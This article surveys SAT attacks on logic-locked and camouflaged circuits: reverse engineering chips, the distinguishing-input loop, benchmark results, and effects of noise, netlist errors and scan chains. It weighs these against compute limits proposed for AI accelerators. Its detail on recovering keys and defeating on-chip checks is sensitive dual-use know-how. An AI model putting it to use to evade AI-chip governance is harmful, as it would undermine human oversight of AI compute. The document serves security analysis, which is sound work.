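# SAT attacks on locked circuits and the security of compute limits built into AI chips

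## Locked chips, limited chips and the attacker who owns one

Logic locking and camouflaging both hide part of a chip's design from people who can take the chip apart. Since 2015, attackers have often been able to recover the hidden part with the SAT attack, which requires a copy of the circuit, a working chip to experiment on and a general-purpose logic program called a SAT solver. Researchers in AI governance have proposed building limits into AI accelerators, the chips that train and run large AI models, so that a chip stops or slows down when nobody has authorized its use. Someone who bought several of these chips could take one apart and experiment on the others, which is roughly the access the SAT attack requires. Whether the attack would work against a compute limit depends on the details of both the attack and the limit.

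### Gates, netlists and how to read them off a chip

A logic gate is a small circuit that takes one or more bits as input and outputs one bit. An AND gate outputs 1 only when both its inputs are 1, and an OR gate outputs 1 when at least one input is 1. NAND and NOR gates output the opposite of AND and OR. An XOR gate outputs 1 when its two inputs differ, and an XNOR gate outputs 1 when they match. Digital chips consist of connected gates and flip-flops, which hold a bit from one clock tick to the next. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) gives figures of four transistors per standard gate and 80 billion transistors in Nvidia's H100, an AI accelerator. That would make 20 billion gates if none of the transistors were used for memory.

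A netlist is the list of a circuit's gates and the wires between them. It omits their positions on the silicon, but it is enough to simulate the circuit or build another that behaves identically. Buyers of a chip do not get its netlist, but they can reconstruct it. *SoK* (Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 187 publications on hardware reverse engineering, divides this work into five stages.

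The analyst first removes the package, usually with acid, and then strips the chip one layer at a time by etching, polishing or ion beam. Analysts often sacrifice one specimen at the start, cutting straight through it to learn the thickness and composition of each layer. A scanning electron microscope photographs each exposed layer in small overlapping tiles. Software stitches the tiles into one picture per layer and aligns the pictures so that the wires on each level meet the vias, the vertical connections to the next level. Image recognition marks the wires, vias and transistors. The software then matches patterns of transistors to gate types and traces the wires from gate to gate. The result is a flat "sea of gates", with no labels to show which gates form an adder and which form a security check.

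This reverse engineering destroys the chip, and dust or uneven etching can ruin a layer, so a perfect netlist requires several chips of the same model. Companies do this work openly, and according to NYU Abu Dhabi's *Design-for-Trust Techniques*, its original purpose was to detect piracy and patent infringement. *Integrated Circuit (IC) Decamouflaging* (El Massad, Garg and Tripunitara) quotes a case from *The State-of-the-Art in IC Reverse Engineering* (Torrance and James, 2009), an overview by two engineers at the analysis firm Chipworks. The chip had encryption hardware and about 12,000 gates of digital logic, and the analysts obtained its encryption keys and a running simulation of the whole chip.

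It is less clear whether anyone can do the same to a current AI accelerator. Chakraborty, Jayasankaran and colleagues write in *Keynote*, a survey of logic locking, that shrinking transistors have not hampered reverse engineering, but published work offers little support for this claim. Karadağ and colleagues found that publications on extracting netlists from chips deal mostly with manufacturing generations from 180 down to 28 nanometres, which the industry introduced between 1999 and 2010. Only four publications cover later generations, which include those used for current AI accelerators, and none covers the newest.

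X-rays can also image a chip's wiring in three dimensions. *LamNI*, which describes one instrument for doing this, reports an image of a 16-nanometre chip with a resolution of about 19 nanometres. The imaged volume was about 49 micrometres on a side and 8 micrometres deep, a tiny part of the whole chip. Published results are a poor guide to what a government laboratory can do, however. Good equipment costs millions of dollars, and according to Karadağ and colleagues it is used mainly for national security and supply-chain checks, where few people have reason to publish.

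### Hiding a piece of the design

Most of the worry about copying arises because many companies design chips but leave the manufacturing to someone else. Chakraborty and colleagues count roughly 1,350 of them. Such a company sends its finished layout to a foundry, often abroad, which then knows the position of every transistor. A dishonest foundry could copy the design for its own product, or make more chips than the customer ordered and sell the surplus. A dishonest buyer has no layout file but can recover the design by imaging the chip.

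Logic locking counters both threats by leaving the key out of the layout. The designer cuts a wire that carries a bit *w* and inserts an XOR gate, with *w* on one input and a new key bit *k* on the other. The gate passes *w* unchanged when *k* is 0 and flips it when *k* is 1, and the resulting error may reach the chip's outputs. An XNOR gate instead passes the bit when the key is 1. With these gates alone, an attacker could read the key from the gate types, so designers also add inverters, which their software merges into the nearby logic. Chakraborty and colleagues give an example with three key gates whose correct key is 100. Real locks use up to a few hundred bits.

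The foundry builds the circuit without seeing the key. The designer later loads the key into protected memory on each chip it intends to sell. Surplus chips don't receive the key, so they produce wrong outputs. The basic lock uses one key for the whole production run, so a single leak would unlock every chip. Designers can encrypt this common key differently for each chip, but the locked circuit still takes the same bits after decryption.

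Shamsi, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Circuit Obfuscation and Oracle-guided Attacks*, put the idea in a line of algebra. Write *c*ₒ(*i*) for the output of the original circuit on input *i*, and *c*ₑ(*i*, *k*) for the output of the locked circuit on the same input under the key *k*. A correct key *k*\* is one for which

*c*ₑ(*i*, *k*\*) = *c*ₒ(*i*) for every input *i*.

More than one key may satisfy this, and an attacker is content with any of them.

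Camouflaging hides the secret in the shape of the gates instead. *A Tutorial on Design Obfuscation* (2021) describes a cell that can work as a NAND, a NOR or an XOR gate, with the same layout except for which of its vias conduct. The others are dummies, with a gap that the designer hopes is too small to notice. According to the tutorial, the best laboratories may still identify the dummies, and deliberately broken vias are awkward to produce in modern processes, which form vias and wires in a single step. The foundry also has to know which vias are real, so, as Shamsi and colleagues point out, camouflaging keeps the design only from the buyer, while locking keeps it from the foundry as well.

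Three candidates for one gate is not much of a secret if somebody can test the gate directly.

| Inputs | NAND | NOR | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Two tests are enough to identify the gate. The inputs 0, 0 single out XOR, and 0, 1 then separates NAND from NOR. The inputs 1, 1 don't help, because all three gates give 0. In a real chip, however, the gate is one of thousands, some of them also camouflaged, and the attacker can reach it only through the chip's own inputs and outputs. One circuit that El Massad and colleagues attacked has 2,406 gates, 63 of them camouflaged. Each of the 63 could be any of three types, so there are 3⁶³ combinations, or about 10³⁰, far too many to try one by one.

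Two bits can encode which of three types a gate is. The unknown gates of a camouflaged circuit can therefore be modeled as unknown key bits, and the same mathematics applies to attacking camouflaged and locked circuits. *Hardware-Efficient Compound IC Protection with Lightweight Cryptography* (2026) distinguishes an attacker who has only the locked netlist from one who also has a working chip and can apply inputs to it and read the outputs. The literature calls that chip an oracle, and an attacker can buy one at the retail price if the product is on open sale.

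### What a SAT solver does

SAT is short for satisfiability. A SAT solver takes a logical formula whose variables can each be true (1) or false (0), and looks for values that make the whole formula true. Here is a formula in three variables:

(*a* or *b*) and (not *a* or *c*) and (not *b* or not *c*)

Every bracket must be true. Suppose the solver tries *a* = 1. The second bracket then forces *c* = 1, the third forces *b* = 0, and the first is already true. The solver returns *a* = 1, *b* = 0, *c* = 1.

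Adding two more brackets, (not *a* or *b*) and (*a* or *c*), makes the formula unsolvable. Setting *a* = 1 forces both *b* and *c* to be 1, which makes the third bracket false. Setting *a* = 0 forces *b* = 1 through the first bracket and *c* = 1 through the last, so the third is false again. The solver then reports that the formula has no solution, which is proof that none exists and not just a sign that the search failed to find one.

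A formula with *n* variables has 2ⁿ possible combinations of values, so checking them all soon becomes impractical as *n* grows. A modern solver guesses the value of one variable and works out which other values that guess forces. When it reaches a contradiction, it adds a condition to the formula that rules out every combination with the same cause. Nobody knows a method that is fast on all formulas, and most computer scientists think none exists. But solvers often finish quickly on formulas that come from real engineering problems, even with very many variables.

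Circuits translate into such formulas gate by gate. An AND gate with inputs *a* and *b* and output *c* becomes three brackets: (not *a* or not *b* or *c*), (*a* or not *c*) and (*b* or not *c*). The formula for a whole netlist grows in proportion to the number of gates, and the bits of an unknown key are additional variables in it. Each observation of a working chip narrows down the possible values of those bits. If the wire into an XOR key gate must carry 1 for some input, and the oracle shows that the gate's output is also 1, then *k* must be 0. The SAT attack accumulates such deductions, with the solver choosing which inputs to try.

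### Limits on AI chips

A compute limit would restrict how much work an AI chip does, or whether it works at all, unless somebody with authority has approved. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, proposed an operating license that the chip's maker or a regulator renews periodically, at first to enforce export controls and later perhaps to back international agreements on AI. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, describe licenses that unlock a set amount of computation, after which the chip shuts down or runs at reduced capacity. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes using the same mechanism to make it possible to pause AI development worldwide. These proposals are mostly still plans. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates on-chip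 metering of computation as still in need of research and cites an earlier review that found no working prototypes. Chip security has mostly protected the user from outsiders, but with these limits, as O'Gara and colleagues put it, "the users themselves could be attackers". The owner has physical access to the chip, has time, and may gain a great deal of money or military advantage from removing the limit. CNAS uses the word "adversary" for anyone who tries to get around such a mechanism, including an ordinary company evading a rule, and warns that commercial protections are not typically designed to stop a well-resourced attacker with physical access.

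The Chip Security Act, the bill now closest to passing in the United States, would require exported chips to have a mechanism for verifying whether someone has diverted them illegally, but it would not limit what they compute. Congress was negotiating it in November 2026 as part of its annual defense bill. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, notes that periodic on-site inspections would be enough to satisfy it. Accounts differ on whether the tracking requirements are feasible. The Semiconductor Industry Association called them "potentially infeasible", while Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says that Nvidia's representatives privately told him they could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

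### What "extracting" a limit could mean

"Extracting" a chip's limit could mean learning the limit's design, learning a secret that authorizes use, or making the chip run without authorization. With a locked circuit, there is little need to distinguish these, because the locking key is the secret, it supplies the missing part of the design, and a foundry that has it can activate every surplus chip. With a compute limit, an attacker can achieve one of the three without getting closer to the others.

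An attacker who learns the design has the netlist of the circuits that enforce the limit. That may help them very little, since some designers would make it public. Ansari reports that Petrie and colleagues recommend using open-source security designs as the basis for a separate guarded processor that supervises the AI chip. Anyone could read those designs, so the limit would have to hold even against attackers who knew them. A netlist might still show an attacker who plans to tamper with the check where on the chip it takes place.

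A secret that authorizes use need not be on the chip at all. In Petrie's main design, the authorizer signs each license with a private key that it keeps to itself, and the chip stores only the matching public key, which it uses to check the signature. Someone who knew everything about the chip would still not have the private key. Petrie also sketches variants that do store secrets on the chip, and advises making each secret unique so that reading one does not unlock many chips. Some location checks also depend on a secret stored on the chip. O'Gara and colleagues describe chips that sign their replies with a private key held inside. An owner who managed to read that key could load it onto another chip and have that chip reply from an approved country.

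An owner may not need any secret to run a chip without authorization. If the owner can falsify the meter that counts the chip's work, or defeat the part that slows the chip down, the chip can do more computation than its license allows, even though the signing key stays safe with the authorizer. Petrie therefore lists physical tampering, extracting secrets and forging licenses as separate threats with separate defenses.

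Tampering and stealing a signing key also differ in scale. Tampering may have to be repeated on every chip, at a cost each time, while a stolen key opens all the chips that accept it. Petrie's stated aim is to prevent the unauthorized use of 10,000 chips or more. Stealing the signing key would defeat that aim, but freeing a single chip after months in a laboratory would not.

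## How the oracle-guided SAT attack works

An attacker can easily find the key bit of a single XOR gate, but in a circuit with dozens of key gates, most outputs depend on several unknown bits. The attacker then has to work out which inputs to try and when to stop.

An attack from 2012 targeted one key bit at a time. Guin and Subramanyan's tutorial *Logic Locking* (2019) explains that the attack treats the unknown bit like a manufacturing defect that leaves a wire stuck at 0 or 1. Chip makers already had software for finding inputs that carry the effect of such a defect to an output. The attacker runs this software on the locked netlist, applies the resulting input to a working chip and infers the key bit from the output. Designers responded by placing key gates so that they interfere with one another, which leaves no input that exposes one bit while the others are unknown.

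In 2013 Rajendran, Sam, Sinanoglu and Karri extended this defense to camouflaging. They argued that if the hidden gates interfere, an attacker has to try every combination of gate types. They estimated that this would take several thousand years at a billion inputs per second for the circuit with 63 camouflaged gates mentioned earlier.

The SAT attack gets around the interference by ruling out whole keys instead of isolating individual bits. The solver keeps track of how the bits depend on each other.

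### The loop

Guin and Subramanyan show where a simple solver-based attack fails. In this attack, the attacker tries many random inputs on the working chip, records the outputs and asks the solver for a key that reproduces all of them. Two keys may fit every output so far and still differ on the next input, so the attacker never knows when it is safe to stop. Some inputs also rule out no keys, because every key gives the same output on them.

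Two groups published a remedy in 2015. El Massad and colleagues presented it for camouflaged circuits in February, and *Evaluating the security of logic encryption algorithms* (Subramanyan, Ray and Malik, 2015) did the same for locked circuits in May. In both versions, the solver searches for a distinguishing input, an input for which two keys that are still possible give different outputs.

Write *F*(*x*, *K*) for the output of the locked netlist on input *x* under key *K* (the function written *c*ₑ earlier). The attacker makes two copies of the netlist in software and connects them to the same input *x*, but gives them separate unknown keys, *A* and *B*. A few extra gates compare the outputs of the two copies and produce a 1 if any bit differs. The attack then runs as follows:

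1. Ask the solver for values of *x*, *A* and *B* such that *F*(*x*, *A*) ≠ *F*(*x*, *B*) and both keys agree with every oracle answer so far.
2. If the solver finds such values, apply *x* to the working chip and record its output *y*.
3. Add the conditions *F*(*x*, *A*) = *y* and *F*(*x*, *B*) = *y* to the formula, and go back to step 1.
4. If the solver instead proves that no such values exist, ask it for any one key that agrees with all the recorded answers. That key is the result.

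The attacker keeps *x* and discards the particular *A* and *B* from step 1. An attack with *D* queries calls the solver *D* + 1 times to look for distinguishing inputs and once more to get the key.

The formula grows with each answer, which adds two more copies of the netlist, one for each key. After 70 queries on a circuit with 2,406 gates, it would describe 142 copies, or about 340,000 gates. A formula that size is manageable, since according to Guin and Subramanyan modern solvers regularly handle practical problems with millions of variables. Much of the added formula can also be simplified, because the input bits in the new copies are known constants, so every gate that doesn't depend on the key becomes a constant too.

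### Why any remaining key is correct

Call the inputs tried so far *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ and the oracle's answers *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ. The surviving keys after *t* queries are

*K*ₜ = {*K* : *F*(*x*ᵢ, *K*) = *y*ᵢ for *i* = 1, …, *t*}.

Before the first query, *K*₀ contains every possible key. Each answer can remove keys from the set but never put any back.

Let *K*\* be a correct key. The oracle's outputs are the ones *K*\* produces, so no query can rule out *K*\*. When the loop stops, the solver has proved that no input makes two remaining keys produce different outputs. Any remaining key *K* therefore satisfies *F*(*x*, *K*) = *F*(*x*, *K*\*) for every input *x*, including inputs the attacker never tried. Since *F*(*x*, *K*\*) is the output of the original circuit, *K* is also correct.

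The loop must also end. In each round, *A* and *B* agree with all earlier answers but give different outputs on the new input, so the oracle's answer contradicts at least one of them. Every query therefore removes at least one key, and with *n* key bits the loop stops after at most 2ⁿ − 1 queries. For a 64-bit key this limit is about 18 billion billion, so the attack is practical only if typical queries remove far more than one key.

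The proof assumes that some key makes the attacker's netlist behave exactly like the chip, and that the attacker can apply the solver's inputs to the locked circuit and read its true outputs. The first assumption can fail if the netlist contains a mistake, and the second can fail if the attacker has no access to the chip's internal flip-flops. If several keys remain at the end, they all make the circuit compute the same function.

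### Two small examples

El Massad and colleagues illustrate the attack on a circuit with four inputs, one output and three gates, two of them camouflaged. Each camouflaged gate may be an XOR, a NAND or a NOR, which gives nine candidate pairs. The true pair is a NAND and a NOR. Setting all four inputs to 0 leaves only the four candidates without an XOR, because XOR is the only one of the three types that outputs 0 when both its inputs are 0. After four queries, out of 16 possible inputs, only the true pair is left. The circuit was also a counterexample to the 2013 argument, because its hidden gates interfere and the attacker still doesn't need brute force.

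*Complexity Analysis of the SAT Attack on Logic Locking* (Zhong and Guin, 2022) gives an example small enough to follow every key. The original circuit outputs 1 only when all four inputs are 1. One AND gate combines the first two inputs, a second combines the last two, and a third combines their outputs. The designer adds three key gates: an XOR gate with key bit *k*₁ at the output, an XOR gate with *k*₂ after the first AND gate, and an XNOR gate with *k*₃ after the second. The correct key is 001. The table gives the output under each key for the three inputs that the solver chose.

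| Key (*k*₁*k*₂*k*₃) | Input 1111 | Input 1101 | Input 0111 | First mismatch with the chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1111 |
| 001 | 1 | 0 | 0 | none |
| 010 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1111 |
| 011 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1111 |
| 100 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0111 |
| 101 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1111 |
| 110 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1101 |
| 111 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1101 |
| Working chip | 1 | 0 | 0 | |

The number of surviving keys falls from eight to four, then to two, then to one. The first answer rules out half the keys by requiring *k*₁ to be 0 if *k*₂ is 0 and *k*₃ is 1, and to be 1 otherwise. The attacker still doesn't know any single key bit, since each of the three is 0 in some surviving keys and 1 in others. Interfering key gates prevent an attacker from reading bits one by one, but a solver can still collect relations of this kind until only one key satisfies them all.

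### Hard in theory, easy in practice

El Massad and colleagues also worked out how hard the solver's two tasks are in general, using the problem classes NP and co-NP. A yes-or-no question is in NP if every "yes" has evidence that a computer can check quickly, and in co-NP if every "no" does. A question is complete for its class if every other question in the class can be efficiently translated into it, which makes it as hard as any of them. SAT is the standard NP-complete problem.

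Step 1 of the loop tests whether the inputs tried so far are enough to determine the function. If they aren't, two keys that fit all the answers and an input on which they differ prove it, and a few simulations can check that proof. The problem is therefore in co-NP, and El Massad and colleagues prove it co-NP-complete. They build an arbitrary logical formula as a circuit and connect its output to both inputs of one camouflaged gate that may be a NAND, a NOR or an XNOR. When the formula is false, the gate receives two 0s and outputs 1 whatever its type. When the formula is true, the gate receives two 1s, and NAND and NOR output 0 while XNOR outputs 1. An input that distinguishes the gate types therefore exists exactly when some input makes the formula true. A fast general method for deciding whether a set of inputs is enough would thus also give a fast method for SAT.

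Step 4, finding a key or a set of gate types that fits the recorded answers, is NP-complete. The proof replaces each variable of a formula with a camouflaged gate that outputs 1 if it is a NAND and 0 if it is a NOR, so choosing the gate types also chooses the variables' values.

These worst-case results imply that if no method is fast on all logical formulas, none is fast on every camouflaged circuit. An ordinary circuit with 63 camouflaged gates may still not be one of the hard cases. El Massad and colleagues expected solvers to do well on the formulas that real circuits produce, and ran experiments to test this.

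### The 2015 experiments

They used ten benchmark circuits, most of which researchers have shared since the 1980s, with between 133 and 19,234 gates. In each they camouflaged as many gates as the 2013 paper had, selected in the same way. Five of the circuits are too small to be informative, because with 6 to 10 hidden gates even brute force takes less than a second. These are the other five:

| Circuit | Inputs | Gates | Camouflaged gates |
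|---|---|---|---|
| c5315 | 178 | 2,406 | 63 |
| c7552 | 207 | 3,512 | 65 |
| s5378 | 35 | 2,779 | 56 |
| s9234 | 19 | 5,597 | 79 |
| s38584 | 38 | 19,234 | 128 |

The attack recovered the function every time in under 2,500 seconds, or about 40 minutes. Brute-force estimates for these five circuits ranged from 10¹⁰ to 10⁴¹ years. Much of the difference comes from how few oracle queries the attack needed. Judging by the published chart, it made at most about 70 queries on any of the five, although c7552 has 2²⁰⁷ possible inputs, roughly 10⁶².

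Choosing the gates so that they would interfere gave the designer little or no benefit. El Massad and colleagues repeated the experiment with randomly chosen gates, and on c7552 and s38584 the random camouflaging took longer to break on average. They also report that camouflaging stayed insecure when the designer spent more than five times as much on it. The attack still worked when they camouflaged all 160 gates in one of the small circuits.

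Subramanyan and colleagues ran a much larger test, attacking 441 circuits locked with six schemes from the literature. They recovered a working key for 418 of the circuits, or 95 percent, and all six schemes were vulnerable. For cases where the full attack fails, they added a "partial-break" algorithm that can still reveal some of the key bits. According to Guin and Subramanyan, the attack broke every method then known for locking combinational circuits, whose outputs depend only on their present inputs.

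Neither group's running times include imaging a chip and extracting its netlist, and the oracle in this literature is usually a software simulation of the correct circuit. The experiments therefore measure how hard it is to find the key once an attacker has an exact netlist and a chip that can be queried freely. They give little indication of what it takes to obtain either.

The benchmarks included multipliers and a circuit for the DES encryption standard, but the hardest to attack was a small circuit called c2670. Guin and Subramanyan attribute this to a tree of AND gates inside it. Suppose that *N* inputs feed such a tree, each through an XOR gate with its own key bit. The tree outputs 1 for exactly one input pattern, which the key determines. Each query therefore tests only one key, and the attacker needs to try about half of the 2ᴺ patterns on average. With 30 inputs, that is more than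 500 million queries. Designers soon began adding such trees deliberately to resist the attack.

### Why a few dozen queries are usually enough

Without such a structure, a single answer tends to remove a large share of the keys. Zhong and Guin report that, on standard circuits with interfering key gates, the attack took 76 rounds for a 192-bit key on c880, 55 for a 231-bit key on c5315, and 29 for a 137-bit key on c1355. These results average between two and five key bits per round.

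This is partly because most circuits have many outputs. A wrong key bit often changes several of them, and each output places its own condition on the key. Zhong and Guin tested this by extracting the largest part of c880 that feeds a single output and locking it with 50 key bits. The attack took 80 rounds to break it, slightly more than it took for the whole circuit locked with 192 bits.

The oracle's answer also affects how many keys a query rules out. If the last gate of a circuit is an OR and the chip outputs 0, both inputs of that gate must be 0. The solver can then treat the two halves of the circuit behind the gate as separate problems and prune keys in both. If the chip outputs 1, any of three input combinations could be responsible, so the answer rules out far fewer keys. In Zhong and Guin's example with a four-bit key, the first query returned 1 and removed 2 of the 16 keys. The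 second returned 0 and removed 13 of the remaining 14.

A longer key can therefore be easier to find. In one fragment of the circuit c432, the attack took 138 rounds to find a 76-bit key but only 98 when the key was one bit longer, presumably because the solver found more informative inputs early on. Across nine such fragments, the number of rounds grew roughly in proportion to the length of the key, while the number of possible keys doubled with every bit. Zhong and Guin claim in their abstract that growth is linear for any locking scheme. This is too broad, because some of the locks they analyze require exponentially many rounds unless the attacker first fixes part of the key.

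The running time also depends on how long each solver call takes, not only on the number of rounds. On c6288, a circuit that multiplies two 16-bit numbers, the attack spent most of its time on the last solver call, which proves that no distinguishing input remains. An attacker who gives up during that call still has a key that fits every recorded answer. The key may well be correct, or wrong on only a few inputs, but the attacker has no proof.

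### Counting the surviving keys

For ten years researchers mostly judged locks by key length, the number of rounds or the time until the attack finished. Designers can't work out from these measures how much of the secret is left after a given number of queries. Thornton (2026), in *A Version Space Approach for Digital Circuit Analysis*, computes this by counting the keys in *K*ₜ exactly. The count is easiest to read in bits, as log₂|*K*ₜ|. A 32-bit lock starts with 32 bits of secret and has one bit left when two keys remain.

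Testing every key of a 64-bit lock is impossible, so Thornton counts the keys that fit the answers by representing them as a decision diagram, a compact branching graph in which each path stands for many keys. To build the diagram, Thornton fixes a query's inputs and reduces the circuit to the part that depends on the key. A second program, which counts in a different way, gave the same count wherever both could finish.

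One experiment tested an eight-bit adder with 24 key bits, locked in three ways, on random inputs rather than inputs chosen by a solver. The table gives the number of surviving keys.

| Random queries | Interfering key gates | Randomly placed key gates | Lock built to lose one key per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16,777,216 | 16,777,216 | 16,777,216 |
| 1 | 131,072 | 98,304 | 16,777,215 |
| 2 | 12,288 | 98,304 | 16,777,214 |
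| 3 | 48 | 49,152 | 16,777,213 |
| 4 | 6 | 16,384 | 16,777,212 |
| 6 | 3 | 8,192 | 16,777,210 |
| 8 | 1 | 8,192 | 16,777,208 |

With interfering key gates, the defense against the 2012 attack, eight random inputs were enough to find the whole key. With randomly placed gates, the number of possible keys never fell below 8,192. This gave no extra protection, because all 8,192 keys make the adder work correctly, so no input can distinguish them and an attacker could use any of them. Since 8,192 is 2¹³, 13 of the 24 key bits effectively added no secrecy.

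Thornton then measured 70 locked circuits from Trust-Hub, a public collection of hardware security benchmarks, with keys of 32 to 256 bits. All 70 lost between 4.65 and 152.09 bits of their key to random queries alone. The largest loss came from a 256-bit lock on c5315, after 31 queries. Two locks on the multiplier c6288 lost their entire key, a 32-bit key after 11 random queries and a 64-bit key after 23. Zhong and Guin had found that the SAT attack gets stuck on its final proof on this circuit. Counting the remaining keys makes the proof unnecessary in these two cases, because queries never eliminate a correct key, so if only one key is left, it must be correct.

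The other figures are upper limits on what remains secret, and some are loose. Thornton usually stopped once the count had not changed for eight queries, or after 120 queries. One 32-bit lock on c432 still had 18.77 bits left at that point, but only 3 after Thornton let the attack run for 1,233 queries. Thornton also concludes that the circuit matters more than the locking scheme, but the measurements only partly support this. With 64-bit keys on c5315, 11 bits stayed secret when the key gates were placed at random, and about 41 under a scheme that makes the gates interfere with one another.

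Thornton compared random queries with solver-chosen ones on 13 locks. On one 32-bit lock, 11 chosen queries determined the key, while 11 random ones left 13.22 bits of uncertainty about it. But a random query takes only one run of a chip the attacker already owns, while a chosen query requires a solver call. On another 32-bit lock, 12 chosen queries left 5.46 bits and 100 random queries left one bit. For many ordinary locks, then, an attacker can save effort by starting with random inputs.

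The solver is essential when the key affects only a few rare inputs. Another Trust-Hub family of locks has eight variants on which random queries removed no keys. On one of them, a 32-bit lock on the circuit c5315, 100 random queries left the full 32 bits. Ten queries chosen by the solver reduced this to 24.44 bits in three seconds of solver time. The solver then proved that no distinguishing input remained, so all the surviving keys were correct and the real secret was only 7.56 bits. On a similar lock in the circuit c1908, the first query alone took 35 minutes, because an input so rare that random queries miss it can also be hard for a solver to find.

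### When the circuit behaves randomly

In all of these experiments, the oracle gives the same output for the same input. Ahmed and Shamsi (2026), in *On Oracle-Guided Random Circuit Learning via Stochastic Boolean Satisfiability*, studied oracles whose output for the same input can vary, for example because measurements are noisy or because the designer deliberately added randomness. They modeled this as extra inputs that the attacker can neither set nor see, and whose bits change at random with a known probability.

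The standard attack fails on such circuits. It recovered 56.2 percent of the key bits, when guessing would recover about half, and it stopped after an average of 1.63 distinguishing inputs. A single answer changed by a random flip can rule out the correct key, and the proof that the last key is right assumes that the correct key has not been ruled out. Soon no key fits all the answers. The solver then finds no distinguishing input, which is also how a successful attack normally ends.

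Their replacement uses stochastic SAT, in which some variables are random and the solver looks for values of the others that make the formula most likely to be true. In each round, it finds the input most likely to make two keys produce different outputs. The attacker applies that input to the chip several times and takes the majority answer. At the end, the solver returns the key that best fits all the answers. The method found provably correct keys for some tiny circuits, but most attempts on circuits with seven or eight inputs reached the 30-minute time limit.

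A version that needs less computation picks its inputs by faster methods and leaves most of the solver's work until the end. With 16 key bits and 16 random bits on c432, it found keys exactly equivalent to the correct one at all four noise levels tested, where each random bit was 1 between 5 and 20 percent of the time. With 32 of each on c1355, it ran out of time, and its best keys gave wrong outputs 4 to 5 percent of the time, compared with 1 to 2 percent for a generic trial-and-error search. If every output bit flips with a probability of exactly one half, the answers contain no information about the key, so the attacker is no better off than with the netlist alone.

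## What the attack needs: an accurate netlist and a chip that answers

The proof that the SAT attack returns a correct key assumes that the attacker's netlist matches the chip and that the attacker can apply any input the solver generates. Researchers have dropped these assumptions one at a time to see how well the attack works without each one.

### Mistakes in the netlist

Someone who reconstructs a netlist from photographs will misread some gates. If software identifies each gate correctly 99.9 percent of the time, its netlist for a circuit with 2,406 gates will contain 2.4 wrong gates on average and will have no errors only about one time in eleven. Karadağ and colleagues write that almost all algorithms for analyzing netlists nevertheless assume the netlist has no errors, and that people will still have to correct the results of image recognition by hand.

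*Efficacy of Satisfiability-Based Attacks in the Presence of Circuit Reverse-Engineering Errors* (Tan, Potluri and Aysu, 2020) measured how such errors affect the attack on 20 benchmark circuits and a complete RISC-V processor. The researchers changed the type of one two-input gate in the attacker's copy of each netlist, while the oracle still gave correct answers. They counted the attack as successful only if a formal check proved the recovered circuit equivalent to the original.

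Some errors in the attacker's netlist are harmless. Suppose the original circuit is a single NAND gate, which the designer builds as an AND gate followed by an XOR key gate with correct key bit 1. If the attacker misreads the AND as a NAND, the solver returns key bit 0, which compensates for the error, and the attacker's netlist still computes NAND. If the attacker instead misreads the AND as an OR, the solver first picks the input (0, 0), and the chip outputs 1. An OR gate gives 0 there, so the key bit must be 1, and the attack stops because only one key is left. The result is a NOR gate, which is wrong for the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0).

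In larger circuits, there may be no key that makes the faulty netlist match the oracle's answers, so the attacker at least learns that something is wrong. The attacker gets no such warning with the OR error, although trying a few random inputs on the chip would reveal it.

Tan and colleagues tried every possible position for a single error in circuits with 5 percent locking. For three of these circuits, the table shows the share of positions at which the attack still worked.

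| Error | c5315 | c7552 | RISC-V processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND read as OR | 0% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| NAND read as NOR | 0% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| XOR read as XNOR | 100% | 100% | 59% |
| XOR read as NOR | 35% | 54% | 27% |
| XOR read as NAND | 35% | 58% | 27% |
| XNOR read as NAND | 48% | 53% | 35% |
| XNOR read as NOR | 48% | 91% | 35% |

In most of the benchmarks the only XOR gates were key gates, and the solver can correct for an XOR misread as an XNOR by flipping the key bit. It can correct for a key gate misread as a NOR only if the gate was meant to invert the wire, because a NOR gate inverts when its key bit is 0 but no key bit makes it pass the wire unchanged. This probably explains why many other XOR and XNOR errors are harmless about half the time. A misread AND or NAND gate in the ordinary logic rarely has a key bit in the right place to compensate, so one such mistake almost always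 ruins the attack.

Tan and colleagues also tested random combinations of 2 to 8 errors, and of 16, and found that the attack's success rate fell exponentially with the number of errors. On one circuit, more locking generally made the attack more likely to succeed, presumably because the extra key bits could compensate for errors.

The study concludes that an attacker can't find and repair the errors by brute force. This seems too pessimistic for a single error, because five alternative types for each of 2,406 gates make only about 12,000 repairs to try. With three errors, there are about 290 billion. An attacker can also image a second chip and recheck the places where the two netlists disagree. But the study covers only misread gate types, and real images also produce wiring errors because thin, closely spaced lines are hard to tell apart.

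An absorbed error also limits what the attacker gains. In the NAND example, key bit 0 makes the attacker's netlist work but would not unlock a real chip, where the gate is still an AND. This matters to an attacker who has a stock of locked chips, but not to one who only wants to copy the design. The attacker with locked chips is usually the foundry, which has the exact layout and doesn't need photographs.

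### Flip-flops and the scan chain

The basic attack treats the chip as a combinational circuit, but real chips are sequential. Their flip-flops feed stored results back into the logic, so the same input can give different outputs depending on what came before. The function *F*(*x*, *K*) in the attack's formula takes only the current input and the key, so it can't represent this history.

Attackers usually get around the problem with a feature that designers add for testing. A manufacturer has to check every chip for defects but can't reach most gates directly from the pins. In test mode, the flip-flops therefore connect into a long line called a scan chain, which moves every bit one place per clock tick. The tester shifts in any pattern, lets the logic run normally for one tick, and shifts the results out. The tutorial *High-Level Approaches to Hardware Security* (2022) explains that someone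 with this access can treat the different parts of a sequential design as combinational. Each flip-flop provides one more input to set and one more output to read. The locking key has to stay off the chain, or the attacker could read it directly.

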